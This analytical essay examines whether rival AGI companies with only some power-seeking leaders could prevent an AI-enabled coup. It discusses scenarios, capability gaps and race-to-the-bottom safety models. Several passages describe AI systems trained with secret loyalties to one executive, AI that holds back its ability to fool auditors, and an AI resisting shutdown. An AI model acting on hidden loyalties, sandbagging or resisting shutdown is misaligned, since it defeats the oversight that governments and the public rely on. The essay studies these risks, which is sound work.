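# Races between rival AGI companies when only some of their leaders seek power

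## The question and the terms it needs

An AGI company tries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Several of them now compete to lead the field. Much of the writing on the dangers of AGI concerns what the systems might do against everyone's wishes. A smaller literature concerns what the people who run the companies might deliberately do with the systems, and in particular whether one person could use AI to take and keep control of one or more countries.

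Seizing a country has always required many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to follow the plotters, officials have to carry out their orders, workers have to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely see even an attempt. The research group Forethought argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could end this protection, because a leader could replace the people who might refuse with machines that obey one person.

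### One company far ahead

Most stories of this kind give one company a long lead. A well-developed example is *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario that Alex Kastner wrote in October 2025 for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI. Its timeline and fictional company, OpenBrain, come from the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*.

The story depends on four assumptions. Alignment works, meaning that AI systems end up with the goals their developers intend. Nobody can confidently check what those goals are, either because the tests are too weak or because institutions fail to run them. A single company in one country has a commanding lead. The head of that company seeks power and decides to take over when the opportunity comes.

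Kastner admits that the first two assumptions are hard to reconcile. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is unclear how the developer would know that training gave it the right ones. Kastner thinks that holding both assumptions is fairly common inside the leading companies, while safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about alignment. Harder alignment might even make this scenario less likely. If solving alignment required a government-run slowdown, officials would be watching the company's internal affairs closely.

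In the plot, OpenBrain's chief executive founded the company to cure diseases and fix the climate. As superintelligence (AI far beyond any human's ability) approaches, he fears that the government will push him aside, so he has the company's AI made secretly loyal to him. The government sets up an oversight committee that includes him, but by then the AI systems it oversees are already loyal to him and pass that loyalty on to their successors. The President then merges the rival American projects, which are three to six months behind, into OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders distrust the chief executive and win the right to have their own AI audit his, but their AI is weaker and finds nothing. OpenBrain's AI spreads through the economy, the government and the military, and the chief executive ends up ruling from behind a figurehead President.

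So the one-company story includes rivals. They have a motive to stop the chief executive and permission to look for evidence, but they lack an AI as good as his.

Members of the AI Futures Project guess that, if no AI takeover happens, the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%, and higher if a small group counts as well as a single person. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is 50% likely would have to halve these figures, to between 1% and 10%, to get the overall chance. The guesses cover every future without an AI takeover, including those in which several companies stay level, and the team did not give separate figures for those futures and the one-company case.

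Under a forum copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one reader doubted that slanted news feeds and small acts of sabotage could raise a chief executive's odds of becoming ruler more than about tenfold, which would still leave them low. The reader guessed that TikTok could never have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power. After others pointed out that the AI in the story was supposed to be vastly better at politics than any human, the reader rated such manipulation more likely than not to succeed. Kastner added that the chief executive starts out with power and prestige, and that an earlier draft included a military coup. Kastner cut the coup, reasoning that an AI able to disable an army could probably manage something less heavy-handed. In this exchange, the story's plausibility depended largely on the size of the gap between the leader's AI and everybody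 else.

### Level rivals with different leaders

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's page listed variations they wanted to see: loyalties that company leadership knows about, a President in place of the chief executive, and a power struggle inside a small ruling group. Another variation had two or three AGI companies of roughly equal capability, "only one or two of which have power-hungry leaders".

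That question drops two of the four assumptions, namely that one company has a commanding lead and that its leader wants control. Here, a *lead* is how far one company is ahead, measured in months or in capability. *Level rivals* are companies whose best AI systems, including unreleased ones, are close enough that none can overpower the others. Classifying races by how many companies are at the front and how many of their leaders seek power gives nine cases.

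| | No power-seeking leader | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company far ahead | A restrained leader with a long lead | Kastner's scenario | – | – |
| Two level companies | Both restrained | The reader's question | Both power-seeking | – |
| Three level companies | All restrained | The reader's question | The reader's question | All power-seeking |

The number of power-seeking leaders stays fixed down the column headed "One", while the lead disappears and restrained rivals arrive. The bottom row keeps the companies level and increases the number of power-seeking leaders. Comparing Kastner's scenario directly with three companies and two power-seeking leaders mixes these changes, which may well have opposite effects. The rivals could stop a plot that nobody could have stopped before, but one more person is now inclined to try. We then couldn't tell which change made the result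 safer or more dangerous.

Kastner comments on only one of the two. According to the scenario's introduction, a single group finds it harder to act alone against government and civil society if several teams stay close to each other in the race. The group's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), removes the long lead by placing two American competitors one month behind OpenBrain. But its power-seeker is a misaligned AI that resists being shut down, so we learn little from it about the leaders. Its introduction does make a sound methodological point, that changing too many independent variables at once would muddy the analysis.

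Even if rival AGI companies were evenly matched, power would be far more concentrated than it is today. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, made this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. With one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Having three companies instead of one may be enough to stop a dictator but may still leave nearly everybody else without a say.

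### What counts as a power-seeking leader

Most people who run large companies like power, so "power-hungry" is too loose a term for this argument. Here, a *power-seeking leader* is one who would use AI to gain lasting, unaccountable control if the chance arose, and a *restrained leader* is one who would not take such control even when able to. Three kinds of leader show how this distinction applies.

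A leader who wants the best product, the largest revenue or even a monopoly is not power-seeking, so long as courts, regulators and a board can still overrule or remove them. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a leader is power-seeking. In one of Forethought's short fictional cases, a company automates its own research, then much other work, and raises trillions of dollars. Up to that point, its chief executive could be either kind of leader. The government then tries to break the company up, and he responds by having his robot workforce build weapons and declaring himself head of state. A restrained leader in the same position would fight the breakup in court and accept the ruling if the company lost.

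A leader who wants control "for the good of all" counts as power-seeking. Kastner's chief executive partly fits this description: he wants the best future for humanity but also likes being in charge, and both motives lead him to keep the government out. A clearer example is Forethought's Dr Nathan Reeves, the fictional head of a national AI project, who makes its systems loyal to himself because he fears what Pentagon officials would do with them. He ends up surrounding the White House with robots and promising "more rational governance". The definition concerns whether anyone could remove such a ruler if he governed badly, so he counts as power-seeking even if he would govern well. A leader who took emergency powers that others could really revoke would not count.

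The third case, a leader who has no thought of taking over until control is within reach, is the hardest to classify. Forethought suspects that many people are opportunistic in this way and would act only if they happened to get an easy opportunity. Kastner's chief executive warms to his plan as he learns that it could work, acts before deciding what to do with the result, and becomes megalomaniacal only later. If the opportunity itself changes a leader's mind, that leader was power-seeking all along, even if they would sincerely have denied it. If something else does, such as ten years of flattery, then a restrained leader has become a power-seeking one, and anyone applying the label has to specify when it applies.

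This makes the label hard to apply, since a leader's record before the opening may reveal little, and even the leader may not know what they would do. OpenAI's founders were already arguing over who might set up an "AGI dictatorship" in emails that a lawsuit made public. The difficulty is worth accepting because a definition based on conduct would make the number of power-seeking leaders depend on the lead, since a long lead creates the openings that people act on. The same leader would count as restrained while her company was level with two others and as power-seeking once it pulled ahead, so the rows and columns of the table would no longer be independent.

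### Power grabs, power concentration and AI takeover

The post *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, including when others resist. *Power concentration* is a state in which one person or a small group makes the important decisions and nobody can remove them. A *power grab* is a deliberate attempt by people to reach that state by illegitimate means.

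A seizure of power and a concentration of power can each occur without the other. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government, so someone who seized one institution would still not control all those decisions. Power can also concentrate without a seizure if a few owners of AI grow so rich that they can bypass existing institutions, or if most people lose the ability to follow what is happening and organise in their own interest. 80,000 Hours expects these processes to reinforce each other, since wealth makes a seizure easier and a seizure brings more wealth and more control over information.

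In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain control against the wishes of all the people involved. The forum post *AI-enabled coups* describes takeovers and coups as parallel sequences that both begin when humanity develops superhuman AI. In a takeover, a misaligned, power-seeking AI then seizes power for itself, whereas in a coup the AI seizes power for a small group that controls it.

The difference between a chief executive using loyal AI and an AI using a chief executive whom it will later discard is clear in principle, but a bystander or even the plotter might not see which is happening. The AI Futures Project scenario ends with the remark that the two look basically identical from the outside. Forethought also allows for coups in which people unwittingly rely on a misaligned AI and rule for a while before it displaces them. A leader who cannot inspect the AI's goals would therefore need unreasonable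 confidence to go ahead. Kastner hopes that this will deter some people, but it would deter only those who take the risk of misalignment seriously. For the question about rival leaders, it is simplest to keep Kastner's first assumption, that the AI does what its trainers intended, because otherwise the leader's character may make little difference to who ends up in control.

### Three ways AI raises the risk

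In its April 2025 report, Forethought names three risk factors, all of which depend on AI much more capable than the systems of that time.

The first is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. A company might replace its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction from management, or an army at a tense moment might buy robots whose makers never decided whether they should obey the law or the commander-in-chief when the two conflict. Even if nobody is planning a coup, these choices would remove the human reluctance to obey bad orders, which has been a check on rulers throughout history.

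The second factor is *secret loyalties*, which are hidden dispositions to serve one person's interests, deliberately trained into an AI. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy. In 2025 developers could already train AI to deceive its users, but the deception was crude and took a lot of skilled work, so secretly training a prominent model this way would have been very hard. Forethought expects it to become easier as AI takes over AI research, because fewer people would be watching the process and each generation of systems could pass the loyalty to the next. Detection should improve too, but whether it keeps up depends partly on whether the auditors' own AI is nearly as good as the company's.

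The third is *exclusive access*, where a few people can use far stronger AI than anyone else can. It can arise between companies, when rising costs, self-accelerating research or a government merger reduces the number of competitors. It can also arise inside a company, when executives keep the strongest systems to themselves and AI has replaced the staff who once needed access to those systems.

The factors reinforce one another. An executive could order openly loyal AI to build secret loyalties into its successors, and exclusive access to the best research AI would make those loyalties harder for others to find. A secretly loyal system could hold back its full ability from everyone except the person it serves, giving that person exclusive access to that ability even if the whole world uses the product.

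Competition between equally capable companies weakens some of the three more than others. It most directly affects exclusive access between companies, since by definition no company has this advantage over another while they remain level. It also gives auditors a chance to use AI as strong as the AI they suspect. It does much less about open loyalty, because a head of state can demand obedient systems from three suppliers as well as from one. Executives at each company may still have AI far stronger than anything available to the public or the legislature. Forethought therefore rates the risk as significantly higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several of similar capability.

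## How a small lead can become control, and how level the rivals are

Whether AGI companies stay at similar capability depends partly on how much a lead of a month or two matters. It matters little while people do the research, because a company one month behind has AI about as good as the leader's was a month ago. But the first company to have AI do the research speeds up while its rivals are still working at the old pace.

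### From months to capability

Forethought's coup report cites an estimate by Tom Davidson, one of its authors. He gives a 40% chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates (the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT) in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research.

Thirty-six months of progress in four months is nine times the old pace. Suppose two companies are one month apart, and each gets a steady burst of progress that lasts four months. The table measures progress in months at the old pace, counting from when a company fully automates its research.

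| Months since the leader automated | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 36 | 27 | 9 |
| 5 | 37 | 36 | 1 |

The gap grows from one month to nine during the month when only the leader has automated. Both companies then move at the same speed, so the gap stays at nine. A three-month lead would grow to 27 months in the same way.

The gap also shrinks again if the burst ends because the easy improvements run out, since the rival goes through the same burst a month later and almost catches up. The leader therefore has far better AI for roughly four months, and would have to secure a lasting advantage in that time. Real progress would be less tidy. If it kept accelerating, the gap would keep growing, and extra chips or better chip designs would add to the software gains. But Davidson's figure implies a 60% chance of less than three years' worth of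 progress in four months.

The danger of a nine-month lead depends on what the better AI can do that the next best cannot stop. The length of the lead is not dangerous in itself. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the field for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but OpenAI gained no power over any state.

The newsletter Planned Obsolescence describes how such a gap could turn into control. People will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, by patching software before attackers break in, spotting fraud and defending against drones. While several companies have similar systems, a government that distrusts one supplier can turn to another. If one company's AI becomes vastly better than the rest, the police and the army will have to rely on the company they might need protection from. That company could sell them systems loyal to its chief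 executive, or keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threaten the state's own forces. According to the newsletter, there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers would quickly reach this position.

### How much research has sped up so far

Davidson made his estimate when there was little data. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results of eleven weeks inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

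At 1.9 times the old pace, a one-month lead equals about two months of progress at the old pace, and a three-month lead equals nearly six. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, which would make a three-month lead equal to between three and nine months. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

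These figures are for research that people still direct, while Davidson's is for research that AI does alone. A doubling in 2026 therefore doesn't confirm a ninefold speedup later, but it shows that the feedback has started.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster researchers must be working if AI capability is growing twice as fast as before. Capability grows with training compute (the computing power used for training) and with better software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to more than double for the overall growth rate to double. If compute used to grow at rate *c* and software at rate *s*, software progress has to speed up by a factor of 2 + *c*/*s*, which is 3 if the two rates were equal. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.

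Software progress needs labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, and progress varies with the square root of their product. Doubling or tripling progress with the same chips therefore takes four or nine times the labour. Since ideas also get harder to find, Cotra settles on a speedup of about tenfold in researchers' work, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

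In this model, more computing power can make up for weaker AI. If the leader's AI multiplies its researchers' work by ten and the rival's by only two and a half, the rival could match the leader's software progress with four times as much computing power for experiments. AI's help also has to keep growing in the model just to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra thinks that help could easily grow faster, and that simple extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year.

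Others expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At 1.2 times, a one-month lead is worth about five weeks, so races hardly change. When Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but colleagues at METR disputed the reasoning.

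A slower path remains plausible because coding is only part of research. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the models did best on well-defined coding and data analysis, and fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that in a newer test, none of the strongest public models of November 2026 met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. If this kind of judgement still requires people for years, the point at which a small lead suddenly becomes a large one is also years away. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

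### What spreads the companies apart

Cost is the best-documented force. Forethought estimated that the cost of developing frontier models was growing 2.5-fold a year, and cited a forecast that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Training a model is very expensive but serving one more customer costs little, which are the usual conditions for a natural monopoly. Few companies can keep up with the largest cloud companies, which have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, according to a June report in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

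The company that is ahead may also get a growing share of the money. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. A company can spend revenue on computing power to make better models, which bring in more revenue. If these growth rates lasted, they would create a large gap in resources within two years, although Google can pay for its AI out of its other businesses.

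Automated research strengthens this loop because better AI now speeds up work on its successor. Automation alone does not lengthen the lead, measured in months, because the rival in the table above reaches every milestone exactly one month after the leader. The lead grows only if the leader uses its temporary advantage to slow others down or to get resources that they cannot.

Forethought lists several ways a leader could shut its rivals out. The leader could buy up chips, including ones that its own AI has designed. It could lobby for restrictions on its competitors, and a threat of war would give it a plausible national security argument. It could sabotage rivals' training runs or make their AI secretly loyal to itself. A government could also favour one company by merging the others into it. The evidence for these methods is weaker than the evidence for rising costs. OpenAI was already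 designing its own chips in early 2025, and a US congressional commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AI, but neither is an example of a leader shutting its rivals out.

### What pulls them together

According to Forethought, the computing power needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Since costs at the frontier also rise 2.5-fold a year, staying at the front costs about seven and a half times as much as staying one year behind. A company that cannot afford to lead can therefore still follow. This assumes that followers learn the better methods. If the leader's AI discovers them and the leader keeps them secret, the cost of a given capability falls only for the leader.

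Outsiders cannot easily measure how much such secrets would help a rival, but Anthropic evidently thinks they would help a lot. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

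Such information does spread between companies. Employees who change companies take their knowledge with them, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Competitors can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Both would probably spread less information once AI does the research, because fewer employees would understand the latest methods and nobody outside the company can query a model it has not released.

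Stealing a model would get around both problems, since the thief could run the copy immediately. Forethought expects attempted thefts to increase as models become more valuable. However, a theft closes the gap only on the day it happens, and the thief still needs enough chips to run and improve the model.

The number of competitors has grown too. In a dataset that Forethought cites, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to the frontier in early 2025 with relatively little computing power. Forethought still judged that the forces reducing the number of leading projects were stronger overall.

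*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models why AI companies end up close together. Each developer decides how much to invest in each ability, gains from winning more head-to-head comparisons and pays for the investment. If each further investment brings a smaller improvement, followers can catch up where they lag, and the gaps among the leading companies narrow. Data from LM Arena, where people vote on pairs of AI answers, fit this pattern. Developers improved most in the categories where they were behind, but kept some distinct strengths. This reason to expect convergence doesn't apply when returns are increasing, as they may be for a while at a company whose AI speeds up its own research.

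So far neither set of forces has dominated. By April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard on a well-known test of scientific knowledge, and the same three were still in front in October 2026, though they have kept overtaking one another. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index changed 17 times after February 2024 and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

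### The gaps in late 2026

Epoch AI and the testing company Artificial Analysis each combine many tests into one score. The table gives October 2026 scores for four companies' leading models, with only the Artificial Analysis score for Kimi.

| Company | Model | Epoch AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 58 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 57 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | 50 |
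| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 46 |

Epoch AI reports that the leading models have gained about 15 points a year on its index since April 2024. At that rate, Google was about ten weeks behind, or about five if the pace of progress has since doubled. Differences this small mean little. Lee's separate analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra an overall score of 166 instead of 169, a difference as large as Google's whole gap. Lee also found OpenAI ahead in mathematics and Anthropic ahead in software engineering, which no overall score can show.

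Google looks further behind on the other index. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and that Gemini 4 Argon came next, eight points below the leader. That gap is hard to convert into months of lead, because the index had just switched to harder tests.

By the end of November, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranked Anthropic's new model first of 74 with a score of 65. That was seven points above October's best, a gain almost as large as Google's earlier gap to the leader. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, compared models on a different set of 206 tasks, in fields from chip design to law. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it did badly at software engineering. They found Google's Gemini 4 Neon impressively improved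 but still considered it overrated. Anthropic and OpenAI were thus close to level, with the order depending on the test, and Google was probably between a few weeks and a few months behind.

Meta and xAI are harder to place. Gemini 4 Argon was sixth in Artificial Analysis's October ranking, so every tested model from either company scored 50 or less. Meta's Muse Wonder Full still led one of the index's nine tests, on work with documents. xAI did better in an older comparison. Stanford HAI (2026) reported LM Arena ratings from March of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. The scale works like chess ratings, and the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. But people who vote on chat answers may not notice differences that matter a lot in research or hacking, so these close ratings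 are weak evidence that xAI is level with its rivals.

The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If progress became nine times faster, a seven-month lead would amount to more than five years of progress at the old pace.

Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026 at four months, or eight points. The leaders used to take more than six months to gain eight points, so a lag of the same number of months may already mean a larger gap in capability than before. On cybersecurity tests, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October.

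Followers also tend to look better on tests whose questions are public, since developers can train on them or on similar questions. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of it relied on private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released, rose from three points to 12. Some of that change comes from harder tests, but a company that appears just behind on public questions may be well behind on unfamiliar work.

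### Why public scores can mislead

A public score describes a model that a company has chosen to sell. The company's best model may be months ahead, and companies wait different lengths of time before releasing a model. Anthropic finished developing Claude 3.5 Sonnet by March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had not released it when Forethought published its report the following April.

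If two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model four months ago and the other finished a month ago, the first is really three months ahead. A company's true lead in months is its public lead plus its release delay minus its rival's. The measured gaps among the top three companies are weeks or a few months, so ordinary differences in delay could make the real leader look level or behind.

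Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that its progress jumped only once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. According to Mowshowitz, one could argue for that reading from the public models alone. Adding the most recent internal model raised the estimated speedup to about 1.9 times, from about 1.7 in the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Anthropic's Haiku. No comparable outside study covers OpenAI or Google, so nobody can yet measure the gap between the companies' internal progress.

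Companies with equally good models can still have unequal power, because one can run more copies or let each copy think for longer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on Artificial Analysis's index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, for ten times the cost per task. That 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between Anthropic and the best Chinese model. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders do.

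METR's evaluators say in the full title of their November update that measurement is getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested only public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A secretly loyal AI that holds back its ability would make measurement harder still.

### What "level" would have to mean

Rivals can restrain each other only if they can match or defend against the particular abilities a company would use to overpower them, such as hacking, weapons design and persuasion. Equal average scores are not enough. A company that was as good as its rivals at mathematics but a year behind at hacking would not restrain them. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 in October, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models look level at hacking.

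The comparison also has to cover unreleased models and the chips available to run them. If patching software is easier than breaking into it, a company slightly behind could still protect itself and its customers. If breaking in is easier, the leader may be able to overpower that company with only a small lead. Nobody knows which will be true of AI much stronger than today's, so a safe definition of "level" would allow only a small gap.

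Finally, rivals have to stay level for long enough, or else notice a dangerous lead and close it before the leader can do something irreversible. In the worked example, the rival has nearly caught up by the fifth month, so a plot that takes a year would fail, but one that takes three months could succeed. The recent median time on top is seven weeks, which has so far been far too short for any company to seize a country. But at nine times the old pace, the leader would make more than a year's progress in those seven weeks.

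## How the number of competitors affects speed and safety

Evenly matched rivals may be able to stop one another from seizing power, but each also has a reason to hurry. A company that spends three more months testing its AI may lose the race to one that doesn't. Kastner's scenario avoids this problem by assuming that alignment works. Economists and AI researchers have instead modeled races in which haste can cause a disaster, and have calculated how the danger changes when more companies compete.

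These models measure accidents, including AI takeovers, but not who ends up in control. If a power-seeking leader wins the race and his AI does exactly what he wants, that counts as a success. Adding a restrained company could therefore make an accident more likely and a dictatorship less likely, but the results would show only the change in accident risk.

### Cutting corners to win

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* companies race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A company's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

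The value of *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If *µ* is 10, a company that drops all its precautions gains only one point on a ten-point scale. If *µ* is 0.5, a company without precautions beats any fully careful rival, however skilled.

Each company values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, or how much worse it considers a rival's success than its own. At enmity 0 it doesn't care which company succeeds, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

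Suppose no company knows anyone's capability, not even its own, and all of them choose the same safety level. A company that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Beating a rival is worth *se*, since the winner's AI works with probability *s* and a company values its own success *e* more than a rival's. The expected gain from lowering safety is therefore *εse*/*µ*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*, because in the 1/*n* of cases where the company would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. Companies stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that number is above 1.

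An extra competitor lowers this safety level because each company wins less often and so suffers less often from its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

The safety levels companies choose depend on what they know about each other's capabilities. If each company knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker companies take more risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the choice depends on the gap Δ between the most capable company and the runner-up. The runner-up could win by setting its safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's. At enmity 1, this is worth doing whenever it leaves the runner-up any chance of success. To prevent it, the leader lowers its own safety level to Δ/*e*.

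The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when *µ* is 2.

| What each company knows | Two companies, enmity 1 | Three companies, enmity 1 | Two companies, enmity 0.5 | Three companies, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 19% | 25% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 23% | 32% |

A third company adds 11 to 33 percentage points to the risk when enmity is 1. But in every row, three companies at enmity 0.5 are at least as safe as two at enmity 1. The leaders' fear of one another's victory can therefore matter as much as the number of companies.

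A third company can also make the race safer. If *µ* is 4, enmity is 0.5 and companies know only their own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two companies to 3.1% with three. Only weak companies take risks in this case, and a weak company is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

Knowing more about rivals raises the danger because close competitors learn that they are close. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 at enmity 1, its safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. By this logic, it is dangerous for Anthropic and OpenAI to know that their scores were nearly equal in October 2026.

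This result depends on the rule that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) models a race between two competitors in which luck also affects who wins. Competitors cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close, and take more care when they learn that they are far apart. Making their positions public was more dangerous than keeping them private only when a small lead almost guaranteed victory. When luck mattered more, it was often safer.

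Which case applies to AGI companies depends on how much a one-month lead helps. If automated research turns it into nine months of progress, small leads may well decide the race, and Armstrong and colleagues' warning applies. If rivals keep overtaking one another every few weeks, the warning probably doesn't apply.

### Racing when the prize is worth less than nothing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every new competitor has its own capability, so adding one brings more talent into the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask what happens when more companies share the same total resources. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes doom less likely but delays AGI. In this model, companies also see enormous value in being first, according to UChicago Harris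 (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work.

When a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. A toy calculation, much simpler than the economists' model, shows why. Suppose that a company's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and that the probability that its AI is safe equals the share of its own budget that it spends on safety. It gains only if it wins and its AI is safe. A single company then spends almost nothing on speed, since it has nobody to beat. Each of two equal companies spends a third of its budget on speed, and each of three spends 40%. Going from two companies to three therefore raises the chance of disaster from about 33% to 40%, even though the total budget is the same.

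Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for a company when the number of companies exceeds a critical level, but companies keep racing anyway. According to Dziuda, this is because a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, for example, that two companies are racing and that the winner's AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, whichever company wins. A safe victory is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, and a disaster is worth −300 to each. The winner can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so both companies would prefer that nobody built AGI. But the loser can expect −0.3 × 300 = −90, so each company still has a reason to race, because winning is 70 better than losing.

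More money always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of companies, it can also make AGI safer, because each company can afford more precautions, but above that number it makes doom more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between two companies more dangerous and a race between ten safer, though *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* gives no reason to think that the critical number lies between two and ten.

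Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, extends the argument about racing at a loss. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, and whoever comes second gets almost nothing. Tan finds that the size of the catastrophe does not affect their decision, because it lowers both players' payoffs equally. In the example, a disaster ten times as bad changes the winner's expected payoff to −830 and the loser's to −900, which leaves the difference between them at 70.

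Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss. The region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse, because more deployments then carry an expected loss but the players don't change their behavior. It disappears if the winner has to share enough of the prize, or if a player's liability for a disaster reaches twice what that player would lose in it.

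The size of the disaster cancels out only if dropping out does not make the race safer. Suppose that the remaining company no longer has to hurry, so the risk falls from 30% to 20%. With the original disaster, a company with an even chance of winning still has a slightly better expected payoff if it stays in (−55 against −60). With the larger disaster, dropping out is clearly better (−600 against −865).

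Race models disagree mainly on this point. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* opposes racing partly because it makes the other side more likely to race. According to Tan, restraint by both sides is stable in a two-player model from RAND, a policy research organisation, if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that RAND's players choose before the race begins, whereas in Tan's model the rival is already speeding up. RAND itself expected incentives to keep favouring acceleration.

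### From two companies to five

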